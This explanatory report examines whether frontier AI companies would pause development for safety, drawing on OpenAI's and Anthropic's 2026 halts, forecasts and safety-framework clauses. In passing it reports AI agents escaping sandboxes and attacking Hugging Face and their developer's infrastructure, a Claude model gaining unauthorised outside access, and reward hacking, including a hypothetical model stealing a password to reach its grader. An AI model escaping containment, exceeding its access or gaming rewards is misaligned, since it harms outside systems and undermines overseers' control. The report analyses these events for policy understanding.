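# Would any frontier AI company pause development for safety? The evidence up to December 2026

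## What would count as a pause

Frontier AI developers, or labs, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 they have published policies on when they would hold back a model that had become too dangerous, and critics have doubted that any of them would stop if stopping put it at a disadvantage. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that they had stopped or postponed some of their work for safety reasons. This work ranged from a planned training run to a batch of security tests, and people used the word "pause" for most of these decisions.

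The best-known request for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include every key actor, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would enforce. The signatories did not want AI development in general to stop, and they encouraged work on making existing systems safer and more accurate. They did not explain how anyone would verify the pause, as Fortune (2023)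 pointed out that month, and no lab announced one.

The letter called for a coordinated pause, which several companies or states make together, by agreement or under law. In a unilateral pause, one company stops regardless of what its rivals do. In 2026 the companies began using a softer word, "pacing", for slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without necessarily stopping. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes pacing inside a company, where managers put safety before speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the field, which requires government and industry to coordinate. These terms can mislead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but in the same essay he announced a delay to his own company's next training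 run.

### How a company makes a frontier model

Work on a new model starts with pretraining. Engineers feed a very large body of text and other data through a neural network, and the training software repeatedly adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it predicts the next piece of text a little better. A large run uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The company can choose not to start the run, or stop it partway. Stopping loses little work, because engineers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and can resume from the last one.

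The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, inside software environments that grade the result. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to favour whatever earned reward. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes one hazard of RL, reward hacking, in which a model collects the reward in a way its trainers did not intend. During RL, a company can stop the whole run, withdraw only some of the environments, or resume from an earlier checkpoint. Anthropic did the last of these in February 2026, discarding three days of RL on a model named Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking.

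Evaluation runs alongside training and continues after it. Testers measure what the model can do and how it behaves, often by letting it work as an agent, which means it takes many steps on its own using tools such as a command line. They run it in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be isolated from other systems. Evaluation does not change the model's weights. A company can suspend tests that look too risky, as Anthropic did in the summer of 2026 with outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models.

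Employees usually start using a model before customers do, and much of that internal use is AI research. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Managers can bar staff from using a new model or limit its tools and tasks. Release to customers comes last, and a company can postpone it, admit only selected users or block some of the model's abilities.

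The stages overlap. A company may be pretraining one model while it trains that model's predecessor with RL and sells an older one, and it can often move idle chips from one stage to another.

### Five acts that share one name

A company may pause by refusing to start a larger training run. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to better secure its weights and improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its makers intend). Outsiders cannot see this kind of pause, because the only evidence is a run that did not begin, and its length depends on when the company would otherwise have started.

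Halting a training run has a definite stop date. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to RL on the company's latest models. It also describes a refusal to start a run, in which OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer.

The same text describes a halt to some of OpenAI's research computing jobs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then stopped running its frontier models in research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It let the jobs resume one at a time after checking each.

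Restricting internal use means limiting what staff may do with a model that already exists. When OpenAI suspected that an unreleased model, Astra, had dangerous hacking skills, it suspended internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic is trying out a different rule, under which it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable, according to Lotz (*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026).

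A release delay holds back a finished model, or restricts access to it, while development goes on. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported a mixed case, in which OpenAI would hold Astra's release for more testing and also slow the model's development.

Of these five acts, only refusing to start a larger run and halting a run directly limit capability growth, because a model becomes more capable when training changes its weights. A company that postpones a launch, or forbids its staff to use a new model, can keep training the successor at full speed. Suspending evaluations while training continues could even make development less safe, because the company would know less about what it was building.

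The other acts can still slow capability growth indirectly, and two of the ways they do so have become important. In RL, a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, so a broad enough ban on running frontier models also stops RL. Where models write most of the code, keeping the newest model from researchers slows work on the next one. Anthropic's 14-day wait works in this second way, though two weeks is short and the wait doesn't restrict training.

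The timing also differs, because customers notice a release delay at once but feel the effect of a training pause months later. The Yicai reporter 刘 (2026) writes in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that when OpenAI announced its August pause, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he still expected new models soon and that the slowdown would affect later releases. The timing of product launches is therefore poor evidence of whether a company has paused.

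### Six questions to ask of a claimed pause

Knowing which act a company took does not settle how much it gave up, or whether it would do the same again. For that one has to ask:

1. What stopped, and what carried on?
2. For how long?
3. What triggered the stop?
4. What did it cost?
5. Who outside the company could check?
6. What did the company have to show before work resumed?

Suppose a developer announces that it has "paused frontier training for safety" after stopping one RL run on 20,000 chips. Pretraining of its next model continues in another data centre, and customers notice nothing. The developer did halt a run, but calling this a pause in frontier training overstates what stopped. OpenAI's August announcement needs similarly careful reading, because smaller-scale training and work on customer products continued throughout (Fortune, 2026).

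Tern's run stopped for 21 days. How much that matters depends on how far apart competitors are. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called Anthropic's six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Tern's nearest rival is three months behind, 21 days is a little under a quarter of Tern's lead.

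Tern stopped after an alarm from monitoring software, which had caught the model using a stolen password to reach the server that graded its work. The company's published policy doesn't cover such an event, so the executives acted at their own discretion and could decide differently next time. If they had followed a written rule, outsiders would have better grounds for predicting the next case. Outsiders would learn something different from a stop that no alarm had triggered. Amodei described Anthropic's delay this way, writing that no incident, and no credible concern about one, had led to it.

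The cost of a pause is easy to overstate. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, leaving 20,000 chips idle for 21 days would cost Tern about $30 million, roughly one day's revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion a year. If Tern moved the chips to pretraining, it would avoid most of that loss, but it would only have rearranged its capability work. Tern may lose more in sales because its next model arrives three weeks late, and nobody can quantify that loss in advance. OpenAI wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no sum. It estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored.

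The public has only Tern's blog post to verify the pause. The firm that rents Tern its chips could see the load fall without learning why, while an outside evaluator with access to the training logs could confirm both the stop and the reason. The real announcements immediately raised similar doubts. 刘 relays a worry among online commenters that labs will cite safety to explain stopping runs that were going badly, since outsiders can hardly tell the difference. Under StanislavKrym's post, a reader asked whether Anthropic had just reached the ordinary gap between pretraining one generation and the next. Neither 刘 nor the reader offered evidence that a company had mislabeled a stop this way, but outsiders cannot rule it out from a company's statement alone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the field needs "predictable, verifiable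 pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions.

The last element is the resumption condition, meaning what the company must show before it restarts. If Tern's condition were that it had "strengthened its safeguards", it could hardly fail. A stricter condition, promised on the day of the stop, would be that the model complete 5,000 varied test tasks without one attempt to break out, with an outside evaluator keeping count. A clean result would support, at 95% confidence, a true rate below about 6 in 10,000 on tasks of that kind (by the rule of thumb of three divided by the number of trials). It would be weaker evidence about real work, particularly if the model could recognise a test. But Tern could fail this test, and the pause might then last for months. OpenAI's condition in September 2026 fell somewhere between these. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn,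 2026) reports that the company said it would wait until it had confirmed the repair of a gap in its network controls and had carried out more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. This condition specifies the work to be done but leaves OpenAI to decide what results are good enough.

### Frameworks, thresholds and if-then commitments

Most written promises to stop are in safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says its framework is meant to guide the company in spotting progress in capability and planning what to do as it emerges. Safeguards may apply before release, during development, or both, and a framework can restrict training only if they apply during development.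 The company that writes a framework normally also interprets it and can revise it.

In a framework, a capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability that triggers duties. Since April 2025 OpenAI has used two, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems with no human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. People have to judge whether a model meets such a description, because no single test score can settle it. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, and tightened its controls on that basis. It confirmed the designation on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), after expert-led tests in which the model turned unknown flaws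 into a working attack on a hardened browser. OpenAI still prepared to launch Astra because it judged the safeguards sufficient, so a company can be required to strengthen protections when a model crosses a threshold without being required to stop.

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated step if a stated condition is met, such as "If our model can do this and we cannot contain it, we will stop training." At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, companies made a promise of this form. They would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set, as described in ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*. Such commitments are attractive because a company can agree to the rule while the condition still looks remote and the losses from stopping are hypothetical. They become difficult later, when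 the same company has a valuable model, must decide whether the condition has been met, and can amend the rule.

### Timeline

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- May 2024: Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sign the Seoul commitments.
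- February 2026: Anthropic issues RSP version 3, removing its earlier commitment to halt development if its models outpace its safety procedures, as Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, reports.
- August 2026: OpenAI announces its two-week RL stop and holds its largest planned RL run until 28 August.
- August 2026: Anthropic reports that it paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.
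- September 2026: OpenAI halts frontier training again after another sandbox escape, resuming on 1 October according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).
- November 2026: Amodei announces that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model until at least January.

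## Three answers and who gives them

People who agree on what OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026 still disagree about what would happen if a stop had to last longer or cost more. Sceptics expect every company to carry on, first rewriting any promises that forbid it. OpenAI's chief executive and some outsiders expect a company to stop when its own evidence shows that its safeguards have fallen behind. Anthropic's leaders and many laboratory staff think that no company will stop for long by itself, and doubt that one should. They think that several would stop or slow down together, or if a law required it. These camps overlap. Jacob Coxon, the companies' best-known critic in 2026, shares much of Anthropic's view of the remedy.

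### No company will stop when stopping is expensive

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in a thread of seven posts on the social network X. He had spent three years on pretraining research, most of it at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives". According to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he said that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake for civilisation, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. Five days later the opening post had 169 million views, 28 times the reach of the safety researcher Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*.

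Paddo attributes this reach to the replies, in which people still employed at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and that the most senior employees worry most. A third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Fortune (2026).

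Coxon's charge was narrower than its reception suggested. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared what would come next, saying "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he also told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" of the two. By his own account he had been there only four months, so he had seen little of how the company behaves under strain. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, which makes a financial motive unlikely, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

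Critics of Anthropic's safety policy supply the other half of the sceptical case, which concerns promises. Put together, the argument runs:

1. A stop matters most when models are most capable, and by then a developer has the most to lose by it, in sales, in investors' confidence and in its lead over rivals.
2. The managers of each developer believe that their rivals are less careful, so each can conclude that carrying on is the responsible choice.
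3. Fear does not break this reasoning. People who put the risk of extinction above 10%, and who see no adequate plan, work at a company that keeps building.
4. A developer writes its own promise to stop and can amend it. When the condition for stopping comes close, amending the promise costs far less than keeping it.
5. So a developer that faces an expensive stop will change the promise and carry on.

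Critics say Anthropic confirmed the fourth premise in February 2026, when it dropped its own commitment to halt. They argue that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can cancel the commitment as soon as its leaders think a pause unwise, because the real condition is then the leaders' opinion, whatever thresholds the policy lists. Some sceptics add that a company that says competition prevents it from slowing down now will have at least as good a reason next year, since competition is unlikely to ease as models become more valuable. These sceptics want each company to state under what conditions it would shut down, and how anyone else would know that those conditions had been met.

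The third premise is weaker than it looks. A person who believes that AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe may keep building it because they expect a higher risk if somebody else builds it first. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic this way, and said it was rational for the company to refuse to stop on its own. Both the sceptics and Anthropic's defenders would therefore predict that people keep building AI despite fearing it. Hubinger's figure is also a personal estimate, as paddo points out.

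The word "expensive" also makes the prediction hard to test. If a company does stop, a sceptic can always reply that the stop wasn't expensive, and then no event could count against the prediction. It becomes testable only if the sceptic says in advance what would count as expensive. One reasonable threshold is a halt long enough for a close rival to take the lead. No company has halted for that long so far, and the halts announced in 2026 lasted weeks.

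### A company will stop when its safeguards fall behind

Altman presented OpenAI's August halt as the company keeping its word. OpenAI "always said we would take action", he wrote on X, if it felt that its models' capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide to handling later safety concerns. To her, pacing means that labs give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than delaying for a fixed period. Her view therefore leaves room for compulsion, unlike Altman's statement, which depends on OpenAI's own judgement.

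Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. He also said the company had a self-interested reason to pause, because more of its researchers would leave if it didn't. Several senior people had just left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Few people can do this work, and a company that loses them falls behind in capability as well as safety.

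The case that these people make between them, with the reasons that best support it, is this:

1. The developer gets the first warning, because it runs the tests and keeps the logs of what its models do.
2. A dangerous model harms its developer early. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents compromised part of the company's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. Such events also drive away staff, and a company that wants to sell shares to the public must disclose its risks to investors.
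3. Managers can limit a stop to the work that raised the alarm, and end it when engineers have made the repairs, so they can usually afford it.
4. OpenAI has already stopped work on these grounds.
5. So a developer whose own evidence shows that its safeguards have fallen behind will stop until they catch up.

The first premise depends on a developer noticing the evidence it holds, and Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives reason to doubt that it will. In August, while assembling transcripts of its models' work for METR, an independent evaluator, the company found that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system in January. It had held the evidence for seven months without knowing it. According to Gonzales, Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. In September it also withdrew part of its explanation of three similar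 incidents. It had said that the models appeared to believe the systems were part of a simulation, but it now judged that claim too strong.

The third premise restricts the argument to short stops. Suppose engineers can close a hole in a test environment in two weeks, but nobody knows how to remove a model's tendency to deceive its testers. A company that would wait two weeks for the first repair might not wait two years to solve the second problem. Freedman expressed a similar reservation to Axios, saying that the length and strength of these efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. Altman's wording also leaves OpenAI discretion, since the company is to act if it "felt" that capabilities were running ahead. OpenAI did not say what finding would lead it to that judgment, or who besides its executives could make it.

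Anthropic has defended a variant in which a pause is a last resort that good safeguards make unnecessary. Days before OpenAI's announcement, it published a long risk report and said that its most capable models would need no pause if the company followed the safeguards described there. On this view, a developer that never pauses may be the one doing its job best. Amodei stated the last resort most clearly in November, when he said he believes AI can be built safely, but "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

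This variant is hard to test from outside, because a company with excellent safeguards and a company that would never stop would both keep training. Only someone who can examine the safeguards can tell them apart, so Anthropic's decision to give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee is more informative than its statement that no pause is needed. Amodei's condition is also unlikely to be met, since managers could doubt the safeguards of one model after another for years without concluding that nobody can build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Mowshowitz is right, readers cannot judge what evidence would change Amodei's mind.

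### Companies will stop together or under law

Anthropic had raised the idea of a joint pause before the summer's incidents became public. In June 2026 it published *When AI builds itself*, a paper on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help build their successors. The company wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", so that society and alignment research could keep up. Scientific American reported that Anthropic promised to spend the following months bringing governments, researchers and rivals together to find out whether a coordinated slowdown could work.

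Many employees of the labs want something similar. In July more than 1,300 of them, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Nolan reports that Pachocki favours both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company. Coxon also raised the possibility of "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities" in a post. He told WIRED that Anthropic and OpenAI could begin by agreeing on limits to recursive self-improvement, and that international agreements might follow.

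Most of these people ask for a slowdown rather than a stop. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, who writes about AI safety, comparing pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to the back. Signing a letter about pacing is therefore weak evidence that someone would support a halt.

Amodei has set out the fullest case for acting jointly, first in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and then in its sequel. Its steps are:

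1. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers.
2. If one company stops alone, a rival soon builds the same thing. The halt buys the world little time, and the company that cared enough to stop loses its influence over how others build AI.
3. If all the leading companies slow down, none of them loses its place, and they can spend the time on alignment research.
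4. The companies cannot arrange this by themselves. Some forms of agreement between them are legally difficult and need government support, and each company would want proof that the others were complying.
5. So one company will not stop for long alone, and should not, but several would hold back under an agreement or a law.

Amodei thinks the 2023 call for a pause included no good plan for how companies would use the time. That year's models could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so alignment researchers had little to study. He now expects that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. This has changed his view of when slowing down is worthwhile, but he still thinks his company should not halt alone.

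The conclusion contains a prediction and a piece of advice, which need different evidence. The second premise supports the advice. But if Anthropic's leaders accept the advice, they will follow it, and sceptics can then cite them in support of half of the sceptical prediction. Paddo emphasises this. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", a day after writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In paddo's view, the two men agreed about the danger, and Amodei reached the conclusion Coxon had resigned over.

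There is little evidence for the other half, that companies would stop if they could do so together. The leading labs have not carried out a joint halt, and the American government has shown little wish to order one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). A company risks nothing by asking for a rule it does not expect to get. Alex Bores, a member of the New York state legislature, advised people to watch the lobbyists instead, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a short blog post, points out that a general pause would also suit a company with billions of dollars in revenue, which would keep collecting it while the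 competition was frozen.

Self-interest does not make the proposal bad, though. If a joint pause would protect the companies' revenue, they have less reason to resist one, which supports the prediction that they would comply. It is less clear whether they would help bring it about if the law under discussion contained duties they disliked.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, agrees that coordination is needed but would pause first and negotiate afterward. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the other side is serious, and then seeking an international slowdown. Work would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Lifland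 thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so a slowdown at home would not be enough. He and Amodei disagree largely about whether an early pause would help bring about an agreement or waste the advantage needed to negotiate one.

### What forecasters expected

Questions about pauses appeared on forecasting websites soon after the companies published their first safety frameworks. One on Metaculus, *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023), asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because they had detected dangerous capabilities. Fifty-two people made forecasts. In January 2025 the question resolved as No for all three companies.

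In March 2024, Metaculus asked a stricter question, *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all training runs* (2024). It required one of the three to announce before 2026 that it was halting every run above some chosen size for safety reasons. When 85 people had answered, the combined forecast was 2.5%, with a range from 1% to 5%. By October 2025, with less than three months left, it had fallen to 0.1%. A play-money version, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, showed 4% at one point. It specified that "the length of the pause does not matter", so even a one-day pause would have counted if it covered every run above the chosen size.

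Metaculus also asked whether three or more frontier labs would issue a joint statement committing to constrain their AI's capabilities before 2026. The forecast shown beside the training question was 10%, and Metaculus resolved it as No. Fifteen forecasters had estimated when artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, would arrive under each outcome. They expected it in May 2030 if the labs made the commitment and in April 2028 if they did not. Fifteen forecasters are too few for the dates to mean much, but the two-year gap suggests they thought a joint commitment would either slow the labs or come in a world where AI was progressing more slowly anyway.

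The exchange Kalshi let people bet real money on a much looser question, whether xAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI would pause "any AI research training or development for safety reasons" before 2027. The contract terms cover a pause on any model or in any other AI research. ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* showed a price implying a 10% chance in early June 2026, and Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* showed 13% the same month. About two months later, OpenAI announced its RL halt, which fits the plain words of the question.

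The bettors' estimate may have been reasonable, since events with a 10% chance do happen. The market was also tiny, with about $5,000 traded in total and $4 in the preceding day. Kalshi barred employees of the four companies from trading, so the people most likely to know about a coming halt could not legitimately move the price. Still, the bettors thought even a small safety pause unlikely a few weeks before the Hugging Face attack made one attractive. Their low estimate is a reason not to treat the absence of past pauses as strong evidence about the next one.

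Forecasters did better on the stricter questions, where the correct answer was No each time. None of these questions was about a halt that lasts for months or makes a company lose its lead, so the numbers are not direct evidence for or against the sceptics' central claim. Surveys of AI researchers have more often measured worry about AI, which does not show what researchers think their employers would do about the danger. A 2022 poll by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, found that the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI at 5%.

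### Where the answers part

Some of the disagreement is about the companies' safety frameworks. A framework may oblige a company to stop training, merely allow it to, or require stronger safeguards while work continues, and a reader can check which. Sceptics think the wording hardly matters, because the company can change it. People who trust the companies' judgement are relying on the wording to guide managers' decisions. Those who want coordination can value even a framework the company might abandon, provided legislators can write its contents into law first.

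Whether the promises hold under strain can be judged by when companies amend them and in which direction. Anthropic's defenders describe the February revision as the sort of correction any new kind of policy will need. But if companies were only correcting errors, some amendments would make stopping more likely. Sceptics predict that the amendments will loosen the duty to stop and will come as models approach the thresholds.

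People who agree on the details of the 2026 halts disagree about what they show. Toner took OpenAI's August pause as a guide for the future. Coxon resigned three weeks after it began, unpersuaded that either company was acting responsibly. Both can be right about what they saw, because a company that will stop some of its work for two weeks may or may not stop all of it for a year. People also disagree about how much the halts delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland's group estimates, from its own model of AI progress, that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining sets them back by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. The group thinks this figure is slightly too low, but even a delay several times longer would be a small fraction of six weeks.

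The sceptics and Anthropic's leaders agree with each other about competition more than either group agrees with Altman. Both think that rivalry rules out a long halt by one company. They disagree about whether rivalry is an excuse or a sound reason for not stopping, and about what would happen if it eased. Anyone who expects a company to stop because of its own evidence of danger has to show that the company could survive a long stop, or that the evidence will never justify one. Whether it could survive depends partly on how quickly customers switch to a rival's model, and on whether a rival that saw the same danger would stop too.

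The last dispute is whether talk of slowing down has changed what the companies do. Paddo concluded in September that Amodei's agreement with Coxon had "cost nothing and changed nothing". Since then Anthropic has postponed a pretraining run and begun trying out its 14-day wait before new models may help with capability research. Lifland's group estimates that keeping to the wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks. Anthropic has described the wait as an experiment, so the company can drop it.

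## What the written policies say about stopping

A safety framework, unlike Anthropic's 14-day wait, is supposed to bind the company that publishes it. In their frameworks, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft have promised to stop or delay development, while Google DeepMind, xAI and Amazon have promised only to hold back release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the document's second version, dated 15 April. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) connected that decision with Astra's hacking ability. On 1 September the company was still using the 2025 definition of Critical. Anthropic revises its policy more often. Anthropic (2026) lists three small updates after the February rewrite, ending with version 3.3 on 26 May. The clauses on delaying development are in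 an appendix to version 3.1 (April 2026), and Anthropic's notes on the two later versions mention no change to them.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI tracks dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. When a model reaches High in any of them, OpenAI must protect it against theft. If the model is High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, where outsiders could misuse it, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place before release. A model that is High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before staff use it on a large scale. None of these rules requires OpenAI to stop training.

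At the Critical threshold, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The framework's table of thresholds also requires OpenAI, in nearly identical wording for all three kinds of ability, to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

That is the most direct order to stop in either company's policy, but it is loosely worded. Read literally, the halt lasts only until OpenAI has *specified* the safeguards, which it could do in a document before building them. The general duty to keep risk low during development would then apply, and whether work could continue would depend on how well the safeguards performed. The framework doesn't make clear what "further development" covers. It could mean the model that crossed the threshold, every model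 close to it, or all frontier training. The instruction also appears in a column headed "guidelines".

In April 2025 OpenAI had not written a safeguards standard for Critical models. Its appendix of possible safeguards covers only High, and the company expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It had still not done so in August 2026, when it could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical and paused the work that did not meet its new security rules.

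The thresholds are demanding. In biology, a model is Critical if it can help an expert develop a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones, or carry out the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human help. For self-improvement, OpenAI uses two indicators. The first is an AI research scientist better than any human. The second, which would take longer to appear, is a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with the faster pace lasting several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have made about 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate by the time it met this second indicator.

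*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, called the Critical threshold for cybersecurity extremely high. Less than 17 months after publishing that threshold, OpenAI found that a model had met it, so the height of a threshold is a poor guide to how soon a company will have to act on it. The critique also objected that OpenAI did not indicate what level of assurance would be enough for its misuse safeguards, and this objection has held up better. OpenAI lists ways to test a safeguard, such as measuring how much effort a hired attacker needs to defeat it, but sets no pass mark that an outsider could check.

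To decide whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI starts with automated tests. Staff compile the results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI managers and specialists. The group may accept the results, ask for deeper tests, or conclude from all the evidence that the model has crossed the threshold. The group normally does this before a deployment. A model still in training comes under the framework only if OpenAI's own forecasts suggest it could pose a severe risk before release, and OpenAI then chooses the checkpoint to test.

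The group advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decisions. The framework defines leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, can decide without consulting them, and has explicit authority to accept any remaining risk. The group must also try to recommend measures that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Halting a frontier training run is about as disruptive as a measure can be, so a member who wanted to halt one would have to show that no milder measure would be enough.

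OpenAI's most precise rule for stopping is outside the framework. In August 2026 OpenAI described a monitoring system that pages its safety, security and research teams when it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule covers RL and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Astra's predecessor, Sol. Unlike the Critical clause, it sets a deadline and calls for a pause if the teams are still unsure. The pause applies only to the activity that set off the alarm, and OpenAI gave no condition for restarting.

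### When Anthropic would delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans, which apply regardless of what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter. Under them, developers should provide "a strong argument" that a model at a given threshold will not cause or enable a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

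Anthropic's promises to delay are in the policy's appendix on competitors, and they apply only to what Anthropic calls a *highly capable* model. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It also qualifies if Anthropic sees or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would have without significant AI help, and automated research is a plausible cause of much of the increase. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one, so if computing power and better algorithms together normally gave a ninefold gain in a year, the doubled rate would give an 81-fold gain.

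Once it has such a model, or is about to have one, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell.

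Anthropic also makes a weaker promise. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

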